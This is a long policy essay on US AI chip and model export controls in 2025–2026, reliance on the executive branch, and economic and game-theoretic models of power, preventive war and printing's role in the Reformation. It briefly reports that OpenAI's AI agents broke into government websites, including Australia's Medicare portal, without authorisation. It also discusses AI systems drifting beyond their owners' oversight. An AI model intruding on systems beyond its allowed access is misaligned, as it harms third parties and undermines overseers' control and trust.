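The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI diffusion rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened American companies and stifled innovation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". According to CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025), David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had posted a few days earlier, "To win the AI race, the Biden AI diffusion rule must go".

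The new administration still assumed American leadership, and in its announcement it promised to "maintain global AI dominance". The two administrations disagreed about whether the United States would stay ahead by rationing its chips or by selling them widely.

The rule had also not been formally rescinded by January 2026, as the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In guidance issued that May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) still described a policy of "non-enforcement" and reminded exporters that older licence duties for companies based in embargoed countries continued to apply. For at least a year, then, the rule was legally in force but had almost no practical effect, and officials could in principle have started enforcing it again.

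Meanwhile, the administration loosened controls on China, the country that the original policy had tried hardest to hold back. On 13 January 2026 the bureau stopped refusing licences by default for sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge each application on its merits (Mayer Brown, 2026). These chips pass through the United States on the way to foreign customers, and a 25% tariff on them gave the government a share of the proceeds. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s, assuming that American customers had bought 85% of the two million sold so far (CNAS, 2026). That is seventeen times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed India without a special agreement. China might not want them all. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026)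 reports Sacks's remark that China was "rejecting" the chip.

Ten months later the administration tightened controls elsewhere. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a rule meant to stop companies based in embargoed countries from training models in other people's data centres. It also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, saw an unusually high risk that buyers would pass the chips on. The department issued the rule without the usual notice and public comment, and it took effect on 19 November.

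In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that controls on the current smuggling hotspots would push smugglers towards other countries, perhaps in Latin America, and that Washington would then need new controls. They thought officials might eventually tire of adding controls and return to country groups. By late 2026 the United States again sorted countries into those under embargo, those under special suspicion and those with easier access, although it set no national caps.

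### From a voluntary framework to a compulsory order

Chip controls affect who can build a frontier model. In 2026 the federal government also began to intervene in who could use one. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so companies formally had more bargaining power than the government because they could decline.

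Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter did not mention American users. But Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

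Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented because the department was controlling the mere use of a model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) pointed out that the letter's legal basis was hard to judge because the government did not publish it. The company still complied the same day. The government had more power than the company, at least in the case of a company headquartered in the United States.

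The government then let Anthropic release the models to certain trusted partners, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls altogether. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) could not establish what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic may have made real concessions, or the shutdown may have hurt American users more than officials had expected.

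OpenAI's case shows the state's power more clearly. The government asked it to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW reported, and OpenAI at first complied without receiving an order like the one Anthropic got. After Anthropic had lost two models overnight, OpenAI had strong reason to take a request seriously. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice, despite the disclaimer in the June order.

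### The September commitments

On 29 September about 20 executives and investors, including the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to a White House lunch. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes the "morally binding" document that executives signed there and that President Trump also signed. It encourages companies to put internal controls on training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions and hire an outside auditor. The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg said would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose penalties.

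Görgen, a sharp critic of the agreement, concludes that the companies won the right to police themselves. That fairly describes the document but overstates what the companies won, because the terms he describes do not remove the power that the Commerce Department used in June. Trump also said that the Justice Department and the FBI would handle any regulatory issues. The government can still block a model, but it has not set up a regular way to learn which models it ought to block.

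The companies' advantage is therefore mainly in information. Shortly before the lunch, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission earlier in the year. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. The Commerce Department had taken two models away from Anthropic in a day, but it depended on Transluce to discover what OpenAI's agents had done to its own website.

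The government's advantage could also shrink as hospitals, banks and the armed forces come to depend on these models. The government would then find it much harder to order a shutdown as long as the 19 days Fable 5 was offline in June.

### The reliance on the executive branch

All of these measures depend on the executive branch, and the most direct test of that reliance came in January 2025. In his first week, President Trump rescinded President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order had been the centre of the Biden administration's AI policy and, among other things, required companies to report to the government when they trained models above 10²⁶ operations. An executive order could not have repealed the state laws on frontier developers, because that takes a vote in a legislature.

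The Asterisk essay *AI policy must fail gracefully* treats the order as a warning. It argues that AI policy assumes the executive branch will provide expertise, implementation and oversight, and that rules that need a cooperative administration are brittle. Even specialists made this assumption. In early 2025, CSIS thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the Diffusion Rule.

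Later measures were also short-lived. The administration dropped the Diffusion Rule after four months and the order to Anthropic after 18 days, both without a vote in Congress. Quick reversal lets officials correct a mistake before it does much damage. But companies and foreign governments can't plan around a rule that may be gone next quarter, and other countries are less likely to make lasting concessions in return for access that Washington might withdraw.

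An executive branch that wants to oversee AI may be unable to do it well. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy write that the Biden administration needed months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and never reached the broader agreement it wanted with the United Arab Emirates. They doubted that the Commerce and State Departments had the staff to handle dozens of such negotiations. The June order avoided delay by involving fewer people. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

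The executive may also be able and willing to act, but have other aims. Asterisk describes how the Defense Department retaliated against Anthropic after the company refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, including by trying to designate it a supply-chain risk. An executive that can cut off an unsafe model can also use that power to punish a company that displeases the president. While the June letter stays secret, outsiders can't easily tell whether the power is being used for safety or punishment.

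Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027, but the president and the officials who run export controls, on whom current policy relies, will remain. Democrats will be able to hold hearings, issue subpoenas and withhold money. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have already asked for records about a possible diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, and from January they can compel answers. To turn the September commitments into enforceable duties, however, they would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The elections will probably make the executive's decisions more visible, but the executive will still make most of them for the next two years.

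### Countries that depend on American models

The June order showed other countries that they could lose access to a leading model over a dispute they had no part in. Riso (2026), a commentator, wrote in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* that the order revealed how European access to advanced AI "can be withdrawn at a stroke". She called it a wake-up call for European policymakers and said they should make sure they have a say in how AI is governed. Five days after the order, while both models were offline, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a working lunch with G7 leaders in France.

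The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company whose model breaks the rules or restrict the model, but it does not let the Commission keep a model available when the US government orders its withdrawal. The Act's drafters planned for companies that might not comply with European rules, and had much less reason to plan for a company that was willing to comply but was stopped from serving Europe by its own government.

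Governments had already objected to dependence on American chips. India and Israel complained when the Diffusion Rule left them out of the favoured group, and CSIS expected bitterness in Poland and the Baltic states. CSIS also predicted that countries in the middle group would publicly accept the caps while looking for a "Third Way" between the United States and China. They might pool their computing power, design simpler chips of their own or build on open-weight models.

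Using open models became more attractive after June 2026, because nobody can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded. The drawback is that these models are some months behind the best. A country that relied on Chinese open models would also depend on Chinese companies for new releases, although it would keep the models it already had.

Dependence also affects what governments find out. In June an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system. By Görgen's account, OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Görgen complains more broadly that governments in the Global South had no place in the meetings that decided who would have authority over these systems.

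### The case for protecting a temporary lead

Defenders of export controls don't need to believe that American leadership will last. CNAS (2025) argued that the Diffusion Rule, despite its risks, could help preserve US leadership "at this critical juncture". On this view, the next few years matter far more than later ones because they may decide which country develops the most powerful systems first and how safely it does so. A policy that works until 2028 and then fails could still be well worth having. CNAS also warned that even a short pause in controls could let buyers stockpile chips that would remain useful long after the controls came back.

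This is a good answer to the charge that the rule assumed stable power, since the rule's caps ran only through 2027. CSIS was more critical but accepted part of the logic, agreeing that it might be worth alienating the middle group if AGI was only two or three years away and its spread was very dangerous.

Export controls may also cause the lead they protect to end sooner. Suppose that without controls a rival would stay one year behind until 2030 and catch up in 2036. With controls, it stays two years behind until 2030 but builds its own chip industry sooner and catches up in 2032. The controls would double the lead during a dangerous period from 2027 to 2029, but if that period began in 2033, they would have removed a lead that would otherwise still exist. Defenders and critics of the controls can therefore agree on every fact about chips and still disagree about the policy, because they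 expect the dangerous period at different times.

Evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Nobody ever had to comply with the Diffusion Rule's caps, so they can't show whether caps drive countries away from American technology, but the November 2026 rule might. Researchers could compare Malaysia, Thailand and the other three countries that now need licences with similar countries that don't, tracking how many Chinese chips each group buys and how many of its companies build on Chinese models. Because Lutnick chose these countries for their high risk of diversion, a fair comparison would have to measure how each country's purchases changed after the rule, not just their level. A clear shift towards Chinese suppliers would support the critics, while little change, together with less smuggling, would support the defenders, especially if Huawei remained unable to make enough chips for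 export.

A lead of a year or two is most valuable if the United States government and the companies use it to secure model weights against theft, test models properly and agree on rules with other countries. Defenders could cite such measures as evidence that the policy is working. The September commitments are a weak example, because no public body will receive the audits and outsiders may never learn what the companies did.

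## Models of why power persists or shifts

The case for export controls depends on how long a lead lasts and what a country does when it expects to lose its lead. Economists and political scientists have built general models of both questions, some about groups within a society and some about rival states. They use simplified assumptions, often written as equations, to work out what self-interested actors would do.

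### How power reproduces itself

Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, sets out a scheme from his work with James Robinson and Simon Johnson. It starts from a society's political institutions and its distribution of resources, both of which change slowly.

Political institutions assign de jure power, while resources give groups de facto power by affecting which of them can organise, sway legislators or threaten a revolt. Together, the two kinds of power determine economic institutions, such as property rights and market rules, and the next period's political institutions. The economic institutions determine how much the economy produces and how resources are distributed in the next period, when the process repeats.

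An example with invented numbers shows how this cycle can lock in a distribution of power. Suppose an elite's overall power is the average of its percentage shares of de jure power and resources. If the average is above 50, the elite rewrites the rules so that both shares rise by five points in the next period. If the average is below 50, the citizens rewrite the rules so that both shares fall by five points.

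| | Elite's de jure share | Elite's share of resources | Elite's overall power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X at the start | 30 | 72 | 51 |
| Country X after four periods | 50 | 92 | 71 |
| Country Y at the start | 30 | 68 | 49 |
| Country Y after four periods | 10 | 48 | 29 |

The two countries start with the same constitution and a four-point difference in wealth, and end up 42 points apart in overall power. The shock needed to give the citizens of Country X control also grows over time. At the start, it would have to reduce the elite's resources by slightly more than two points, and four periods later by more than 42.

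A shock can break the cycle only if it changes de facto power faster than the current holders can write new rules to protect themselves. A plague such as the Black Death could do this by making surviving workers harder to replace, and a new technology could do it by making a different group rich. Acemoglu calls periods of such shocks critical junctures, and stresses that the same shock can lead to broader institutions in one country and narrower ones in another. A shock can also destroy the state. In Syria and Libya, rulers repressed the Arab Spring protests, and the wars that followed wrecked state institutions.

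Acemoglu's evidence for persistence comes from former European colonies. Where disease killed many Europeans, few settled, and the colonial powers tended to set up institutions for extracting labour and wealth. Settlers' death rates centuries ago still account for about 41% of the variation in these countries' rule-of-law scores today. That is a strong link between early and current institutions for such a long period, if one accepts his argument that the old disease risks affect today's institutions in no other way. Other causes account for more than half of the variation.

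### When elites block a technology or share power

A new technology can make a whole society richer and still meet resistance from the people who run it. Acemoglu explains this with what he calls the political losers mechanism. Suppose an elite receives 10 a year now. A new technology would raise this to 12, but there is a probability *q* that the upheaval removes the elite from power after the first year, which would leave it with 6 a year from then on. The elite values next year's income at δ times this year's, where δ is between 0 and 1. Averaged over time, the technology is worth 12 − 6δ*q* a year to the elite, so it blocks the technology if:

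12 − 6δ*q* < 10

The elite blocks the technology if its chance of losing power is above about 37% when δ = 0.9, or above 67% when δ = 0.5. An elite that cares more about the future is more likely to block the technology because it gives more weight to the years it might spend out of power.

Most governments and large companies have promoted AI instead of blocking it. In this model, that suggests they expect to stay in power. However, the model leaves out foreign rivals, and a government may accept a risky technology because it expects other countries to adopt it anyway. Elites can also misjudge their chances of staying in power.

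Elites sometimes give away formal power to keep the peace. Suppose citizens organise mass protests, which gives them de facto power for a few months. The elite could promise higher wages, but the citizens know that it could break the promise after the protests ended. If the threat is serious enough, the elite may extend the vote, because this gives citizens de jure power that outlasts the protests. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain peaceful transitions to democracy. By the same reasoning, workers who expect AI to reduce their bargaining power over the next ten years have good reason to turn the power they have now into legal rights.

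Legal rights may still achieve less than they appear to. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) show that an elite that loses de jure power has an incentive to invest in de facto power, which can partly or fully offset the loss. The result can be a "captured democracy", which keeps its elections but adopts economic institutions that favour the elite. They illustrate the argument with the US South, Latin America and Liberia. In AI policy, capture might mean that a law on frontier developers stayed in force while lobbying kept every threshold just above the largest companies' models. Checking only whether the law was still in force would not reveal this.

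### If elites no longer need workers, soldiers or taxpayers

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that AI could remove the main source of citizens' de facto power, elites' need for them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Even feudal lords, who specialised in violence, needed peasants to grow their food. Carvalho thinks the welfare state and other progressive reforms owe much to this dependence. If human-level AI and capable robots ended it, elites would have little material reason to pay for schools, hospitals or a basic income.

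He gives the example of a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, cleaners and cooks, and the state collects corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes. With advanced AI, the family could switch the factory to making robots that run the household and farm the family's land. There would be no market transactions to tax. Governments would lose this revenue just as displaced workers needed more support.

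AI could also make protest less effective. Carvalho cites research by Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, who found that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced unrest. This is the best evidence in his argument because it concerns something governments have already done. It supports the claim that AI can weaken protest, but not the larger claim that elites will stop needing the public.

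In the toy model, strong democratic institutions can offset a large loss of citizens' de facto power, but only up to a point. After four periods, the elite in Country Y has 10% of de jure power and 48% of resources. Suppose automation then makes strikes and tax revolts useless. If the elite's share of de facto power jumps to 85%, its overall power is 47.5%, and the citizens still write the rules. If its share jumps to 95%, its overall power is 52.5%, and the cycle starts to favor the elite even though the constitution has not changed.

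Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. He also separates it from market concentration. If AGI were cheap and many companies sold it, the leading AI companies would have less power, but employers of every kind could still do without workers. Cheap AGI might help ordinary people support themselves, although the family in his example also owns a factory and land. Ownership of land, energy and machines would matter much more if labour earned little.

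Acemoglu argues that full automation is not inevitable, because companies and researchers choose what to build and could build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Their choices depend partly on who has power now, so automation is a result of the cycle as well as a shock to it. In an earlier book, Acemoglu and Johnson presented a version of this view and expected AI to lower many wages without causing mass joblessness. Carvalho thinks they underestimated how far AI will go. Employers have a real choice between AI and workers, which unions and governments can influence, as long as AI stays clearly worse than people at many tasks. But if AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly everything, somebody would have to keep paying the extra cost of employing people.

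### Gradual disempowerment

In Carvalho's scenario, an elite benefits from the change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar loss of influence that can happen without anyone wanting it. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. These systems also need people to function, which gives them an incentive to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so the US economy is mostly people making things for other people.

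Competition could reduce the need for people through a series of decisions that each make sense for whoever makes them. A company that keeps human managers may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster, and a government that keeps human analysts may fall behind a rival state that uses AI.

Public education shows how a state's incentives could change. Suppose a government spends $100 teaching a child, the schooling raises the child's lifetime output by $500, and the government collects 30% of that in tax. It gets back $150, so the schooling pays for itself. If AI does most skilled work and the same schooling adds $100 of output, the government gets back only $30. It may still pay for schools because voters want them, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

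Kulveit and colleagues compare the government of an automated economy to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. Rentier states can often buy the loyalty of the army and the wealthy without giving the public much say. The comparison is useful because real rentier states can be studied, but their outcomes vary. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This fits Acemoglu's point that a shock has different effects in countries with different institutions. A country that builds strong checks on its government before automation may therefore be much safer than one that tries to build them afterwards.

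Carvalho expects a small human elite to end up with power, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could effectively pass to AI systems that act too quickly and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, so that even their owners would lose control. Competition policy might help against a human elite, but it would do little about a loss of control that affected every company.

The critique *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a serious weakness, because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and a functioning state, all of which mass unemployment or political conflict could disrupt. Carvalho's own scenario partly answers this objection, since he expects that output could shrink dramatically. A disrupted transition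 could give people time to regain influence, or it could leave a weaker state that is easier to capture.

### Institutions built for older costs

In his second essay on AI and the state for the Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond reaches a different forecast by applying the economist Ronald Coase's theory of companies to governments. Coase argued that companies exist because doing work in-house is often cheaper than finding, bargaining with and monitoring outside contractors. Similarly, a state could in theory let residents negotiate with every polluter over the air they breathe, but taxing pollution is far cheaper. If AI made bargaining and monitoring cheap, some public agencies would lose this advantage.

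Hammond uses taxis as one example in his third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation. City governments licensed taxis because passengers couldn't easily check whether a driver was honest and competent. Ride-sharing apps made this easy with ratings and tracking. In New York, according to the essay, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. Much of the control over the market passed from a public commission to private platforms.

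Easier monitoring can also strengthen a government. Hammond cites a study of the US federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. As railways and telegraph lines reached more of the country, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the bureaucracy grew. So the theory predicts that institutions will change, but not which ones will gain.

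Hammond expects liberal governments to lose power because constitutional rights limit how they can use AI and private organisations adopt it faster. If AI could detect lies almost perfectly from a video of someone's face, the US constitution would protect a suspect who refused the test. But an employer could secretly analyse a recording of a job interview, and a law against this would be hard to enforce. Hammond thinks private cities, platforms and insurers would gradually take over security and regulation, leaving the government with only a few core functions. He expects AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press.

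Hammond explains why a government can lose power without anyone attacking it, but he gives too little attention to force. New York City had few ways to make people prefer taxis, whereas the Commerce Department got Anthropic to withdraw two models within a day. Hammond expects American institutions to begin to crack only in the 2030s and the worst failures to come from 2040 onwards, so events in 2026 can't refute him, but they do show that the US government starts from a stronger position than his taxi example suggests.

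### The reply that adoption is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such forecasts mainly by arguing that the change will be slow. They distinguish inventing an AI method from using it in products, and both from the slow work of reorganising companies and professions around it. A hospital can buy a diagnostic model in a week but may need years to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulator. They also expect many people to move into supervising AI, which would keep human workers necessary. If they are right, legislatures, courts and unions will have many chances to respond before elites can do without the public.

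Figures from 2026 give this argument some support. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey data that Fortune reported in December, and Gallup found that 16% of US employees used it daily in the third quarter. An economy with this level of adoption still needs its workers, and studies of AI's effect on employment have had mixed results.

But adoption is also uneven. Among computing and publishing firms, the Census figure is above 60%. And a national average is a poor guide to the dependence Carvalho describes. Suppose one million of a country's 100 million workers serve in the army, the police and the intelligence services. Automating all of those jobs would replace only 1% of the workforce and barely change the adoption statistics, but the government would no longer need the people who could refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

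Institutions also have to use the time that slow adoption gives them. Legislatures in New York and Illinois produced detailed laws for frontier developers, which is evidence of adaptation. The European Commission has kept a compute threshold from 2023, even though it has a fast procedure for changing the threshold. Under the political losers mechanism, one possible reason for delay is that the people who gain from an outdated rule are powerful enough to keep it. Slow adoption doesn't make a good response likely, so an early date for reviewing a rule is useful even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of adoption.

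### When a declining state prefers to fight

Protesters who don't trust an elite's promises have the same problem as a state facing a rising rival. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that one mechanism can explain coups, civil wars and wars between states. In each case, two sides could divide some benefit peacefully, but the side that will be stronger later can't commit to keeping that division.

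Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), gives the standard version for states. Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide a benefit worth 1 every year, such as territory or influence. Each year the rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole benefit for good. The model uses four quantities:

- *p* is the rising state's chance of winning a war this year.
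- *p′* is its chance from next year onwards.
- *δ* is the weight that both states give to next year compared with this year.
- *c* is the cost of war to the declining state, measured in years of the whole benefit.

A benefit of 1 every year for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). If the declining state fights now, it can therefore expect:

(1 − p)/(1 − δ) − c

If it waits, the rising state will use its greater strength next year to demand as much as it can without provoking a war. This leaves the declining state with a yearly share of 1 − p′ − (1 − δ)c. The most that the rising state can offer in return for peace is the whole of this year's benefit, so waiting is worth at most:

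1 + δ[1 − p′ − (1 − δ)c]/(1 − δ)

The declining state prefers war if the first amount is larger than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling terms gives the condition:

δp′ − p > (1 − δ)²c

With δ = 0.9, p = 0.30 and c = 1, the declining state loses the equivalent of one year's whole benefit by going to war. A yearly benefit of 1 is worth 10 in total, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. The condition becomes 0.9p′ > 0.31, which holds when p′ is above about 0.344.

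| Rising state's chance of winning next year | Share it will then demand | Most the declining state can get by waiting | Value of fighting now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.42 | 6.22 | 6.00 | Peace |
| 0.344 | 0.444 | 6.00 | 6.00 | Indifferent |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 5.50 | 6.00 | War |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 4.60 | 6.00 | War |

A rise of less than five percentage points is enough to cause a war. If the war destroyed five years' benefit instead of one, the threshold would rise only from 0.344 to about 0.389, because the states would suffer that loss once but the new division would be permanent.

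### Why better information would not prevent the war

Both states in this model know each other's aims and agree on each side's chance of winning a war, now and later. They also know that some deals would be better for both than war. Suppose p′ is 0.50 and they consider a permanent split that gives the declining state 65% and the rising state 35%. The declining state would get 6.5, more than the 6 it expects from war. The rising state would get 3.5, compared with 2 from a war in which it, too, lost one year's benefit. But next year the rising state could demand 60%, and the declining state would have to accept. Both states know this, so the declining state can't rely on the rising state's promise to settle for 35%.

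More inspections or a hotline between leaders wouldn't solve this problem, because the states already agree on the facts. Fearon adds that the declining state may fight even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. Better information can help prevent the many wars that start from miscalculation, but it can also make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of Hitler's aims.

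Powell's version of the model gives more reason for hope. He shows that peace must fail when the shift in power over one period is larger than the amount the two sides save by not fighting. Suppose war destroys a fraction *d* of everything in dispute, and both states care almost as much about the future as the present. The declining state then fights if its rival's chance of winning rises by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of what is in dispute, and about 43 points if it destroys 30%. If war destroys 50%, the rise would have to be more than 100 points, which is impossible.

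In Fearon's version, equally patient states would fight over almost any rise in power. The results differ mainly because different states make the offers. In Fearon's model the rising state makes every demand and keeps everything saved by avoiding war, while in Powell's the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings. A treaty that let the declining state keep more of the savings could therefore prevent a war, provided the rising state couldn't cancel it later.

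### What the equations can establish

Models like these can prove that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions. Fearon's model shows that two rational, well-informed states may fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to war, which one could reasonably have doubted before his work. It can't show how likely a particular war is, because nobody can measure the chance that China or the United States would win a war next year, let alone after AGI.

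*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon thinks that Germany's fear of growing Russian power made its leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but doubts that this fear caused the war by itself.

Acemoglu's scheme has a similar limit. It allows for entrenchment, gradual change and collapse, but he leaves what decides between them to future research, so the scheme can't predict which one AI will bring. It is more useful for finding the facts that a forecast depends on, such as whether armies still need soldiers or whether a government still relies on income tax.

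Fearon's simplifications can also affect the answer. He treats each state as a single actor, but a president, an army and a group of AI companies may want different things. He assumes that the winner of a war gets its way for ever, but an attack on a data centre might delay a rival's AI programme by only a year. The attacker would then face the same problem again with an angrier opponent.

### Preventive war over AGI

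A state starts a preventive war to keep power from shifting against it. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could cause such a war. They identify factors that affect the risk, apply them to AGI, and consider three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

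The models suggest why both conclusions might be right. Before anyone has AGI, a government can't be sure that its rival will succeed or that success will bring military power. Suppose AGI would raise the rival's chance of winning a war from 30% to 80%, but the government thinks the chance of this is only 50%. The expected rise is 25 points. If a war would destroy 30% of what the two sides are competing for, Powell's threshold is 43 points, so the government prefers to wait. It would attack only if it were at least about 86% sure of the shift. A war between nuclear powers could destroy far more than 30%, which makes an attack even less attractive.

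A state that already has a monopoly on AGI knows more, because it has seen what AGI can do and can reasonably expect its rival to catch up. If the rival has a 5% chance of winning now and would have a 50% chance once it had its own AGI, the expected rise is 45 percentage points. That rise is nearly certain and just passes the same threshold. The state with the monopoly might also expect to win quickly and with less destruction, which would lower the threshold. If war destroyed only 10% of the benefit, a rise of 11 points would be enough.

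*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also starts from Fearon but argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The two analyses differ partly because they concern different technologies. If leaders believed that superintelligence would give their rival permanent control, the expected shift in power would be nearly as large as possible, and even a very destructive war might seem better than waiting. The disagreement therefore depends heavily on how confident governments will be about the size of the shift and how early they will see it coming.

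The risk of war also depends on whether power shifts smoothly or in a jump. States sometimes bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a mountain pass. Powell describes Fearon's result that, in such cases, states keep making new deals and never fight if each small concession changes the balance only slightly. War becomes possible when one more concession would make a sudden, large difference. Advanced chips may be similar. If each shipment makes the buyer slightly stronger, the seller can keep adjusting the terms, but if one more shipment could let the buyer finish an AGI system with great military value, the seller may refuse any deal. Gradual progress in AI therefore reduces the risk of war in these models, even if the total shift in power is the same as in a sudden jump.

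### Whether AI could make promises enforceable

All these results assume that nobody can enforce a promise between states. Inside a country, people can sign contracts with strangers because courts will punish whoever breaks them. Rival great powers have never had an equivalent they both trusted. AI might provide one, for example if two governments jointly built a system, gave it control of certain weapons or data centres, and had it act against whichever side broke their agreement.

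In the earlier example, the two governments wouldn't need to trust such a system completely. With the 65/35 split, the declining state gets 6.5 if the agreement holds. If the agreement fails after a year, it gets 4.25, made up of 0.65 in the first year and 3.6 from later years. Fighting now is worth 6, so the declining state would accept the agreement if it thought the system had at least a 78% chance of working. With a more generous split of 75/25, a 52% chance would be enough, and the rising state would still get more than it could expect from war.

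The governments would still have to trust the system quite a lot, and inspecting a model's weights doesn't reliably show how the model will behave. Each side would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the system. They would also need to have it working before the shift in power that it was supposed to manage. If the same advances in AI produced both the shift and the means of enforcement, the dangerous period might come before the system was ready.

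Successful enforcement would create a different risk, because an agreement that nobody could break would preserve the division of power from the day it was signed, including its mistakes. If the system obeyed the two leaders rather than their countries' institutions, the leaders could also use it to protect themselves against their own legislatures and voters. This would solve the commitment problem between the two states by removing the citizens' remaining power to make their leaders change course.

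## Historical studies of technology and power

Models can't show whether new technologies more often overturn a distribution of power or reinforce it, so forecasters tend to rely on famous examples. In *The Narrow Path*, an interview from the Center for Humane Technology, Samuel Hammond argues that AGI would change institutions as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but in much less time, and that the printing press "arguably precipitated the wars of religion". Economists and political scientists have tested several such examples by comparing cities, states or families that a change affected to different degrees.

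### Printing and the Reformation

Johann Gutenberg built the first European press with movable type in Mainz around 1450. In 1517 Martin Luther began attacking abuses in the Catholic Church, and by 1520 his writings had sold more than 300,000 copies. The Protestant Reformation that followed ended the Church's religious monopoly in western Europe. Historians have long argued about whether the press helped cause this or whether the cities with presses would have become Protestant anyway.

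Rubin (2012), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested the link with data on whether cities in central and western Europe had a press by 1500 and whether they were Protestant in 1530, 1560 and 1600. In a simple comparison, cities with a press were, if anything, less likely to convert. But printers often settled in cities with a bishop, where the Church was a good customer, and those cities tended to stay Catholic. Rubin therefore controlled for bishops, population, universities, distance from Luther's Wittenberg and other features.

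He also used distance from Mainz as an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a city had a press but should not affect its religion in any other way. The early printers were Gutenberg's partners and apprentices, who kept the recipe for metal type secret, so presses spread outwards from Mainz. The table shows how much more likely a city with a press was to be Protestant.

| Year | With controls only | Using distance from Mainz |
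|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear difference | 52.1 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9.4 points | 43.6 points |
| 1600 | 11.0 points | 28.7 points |

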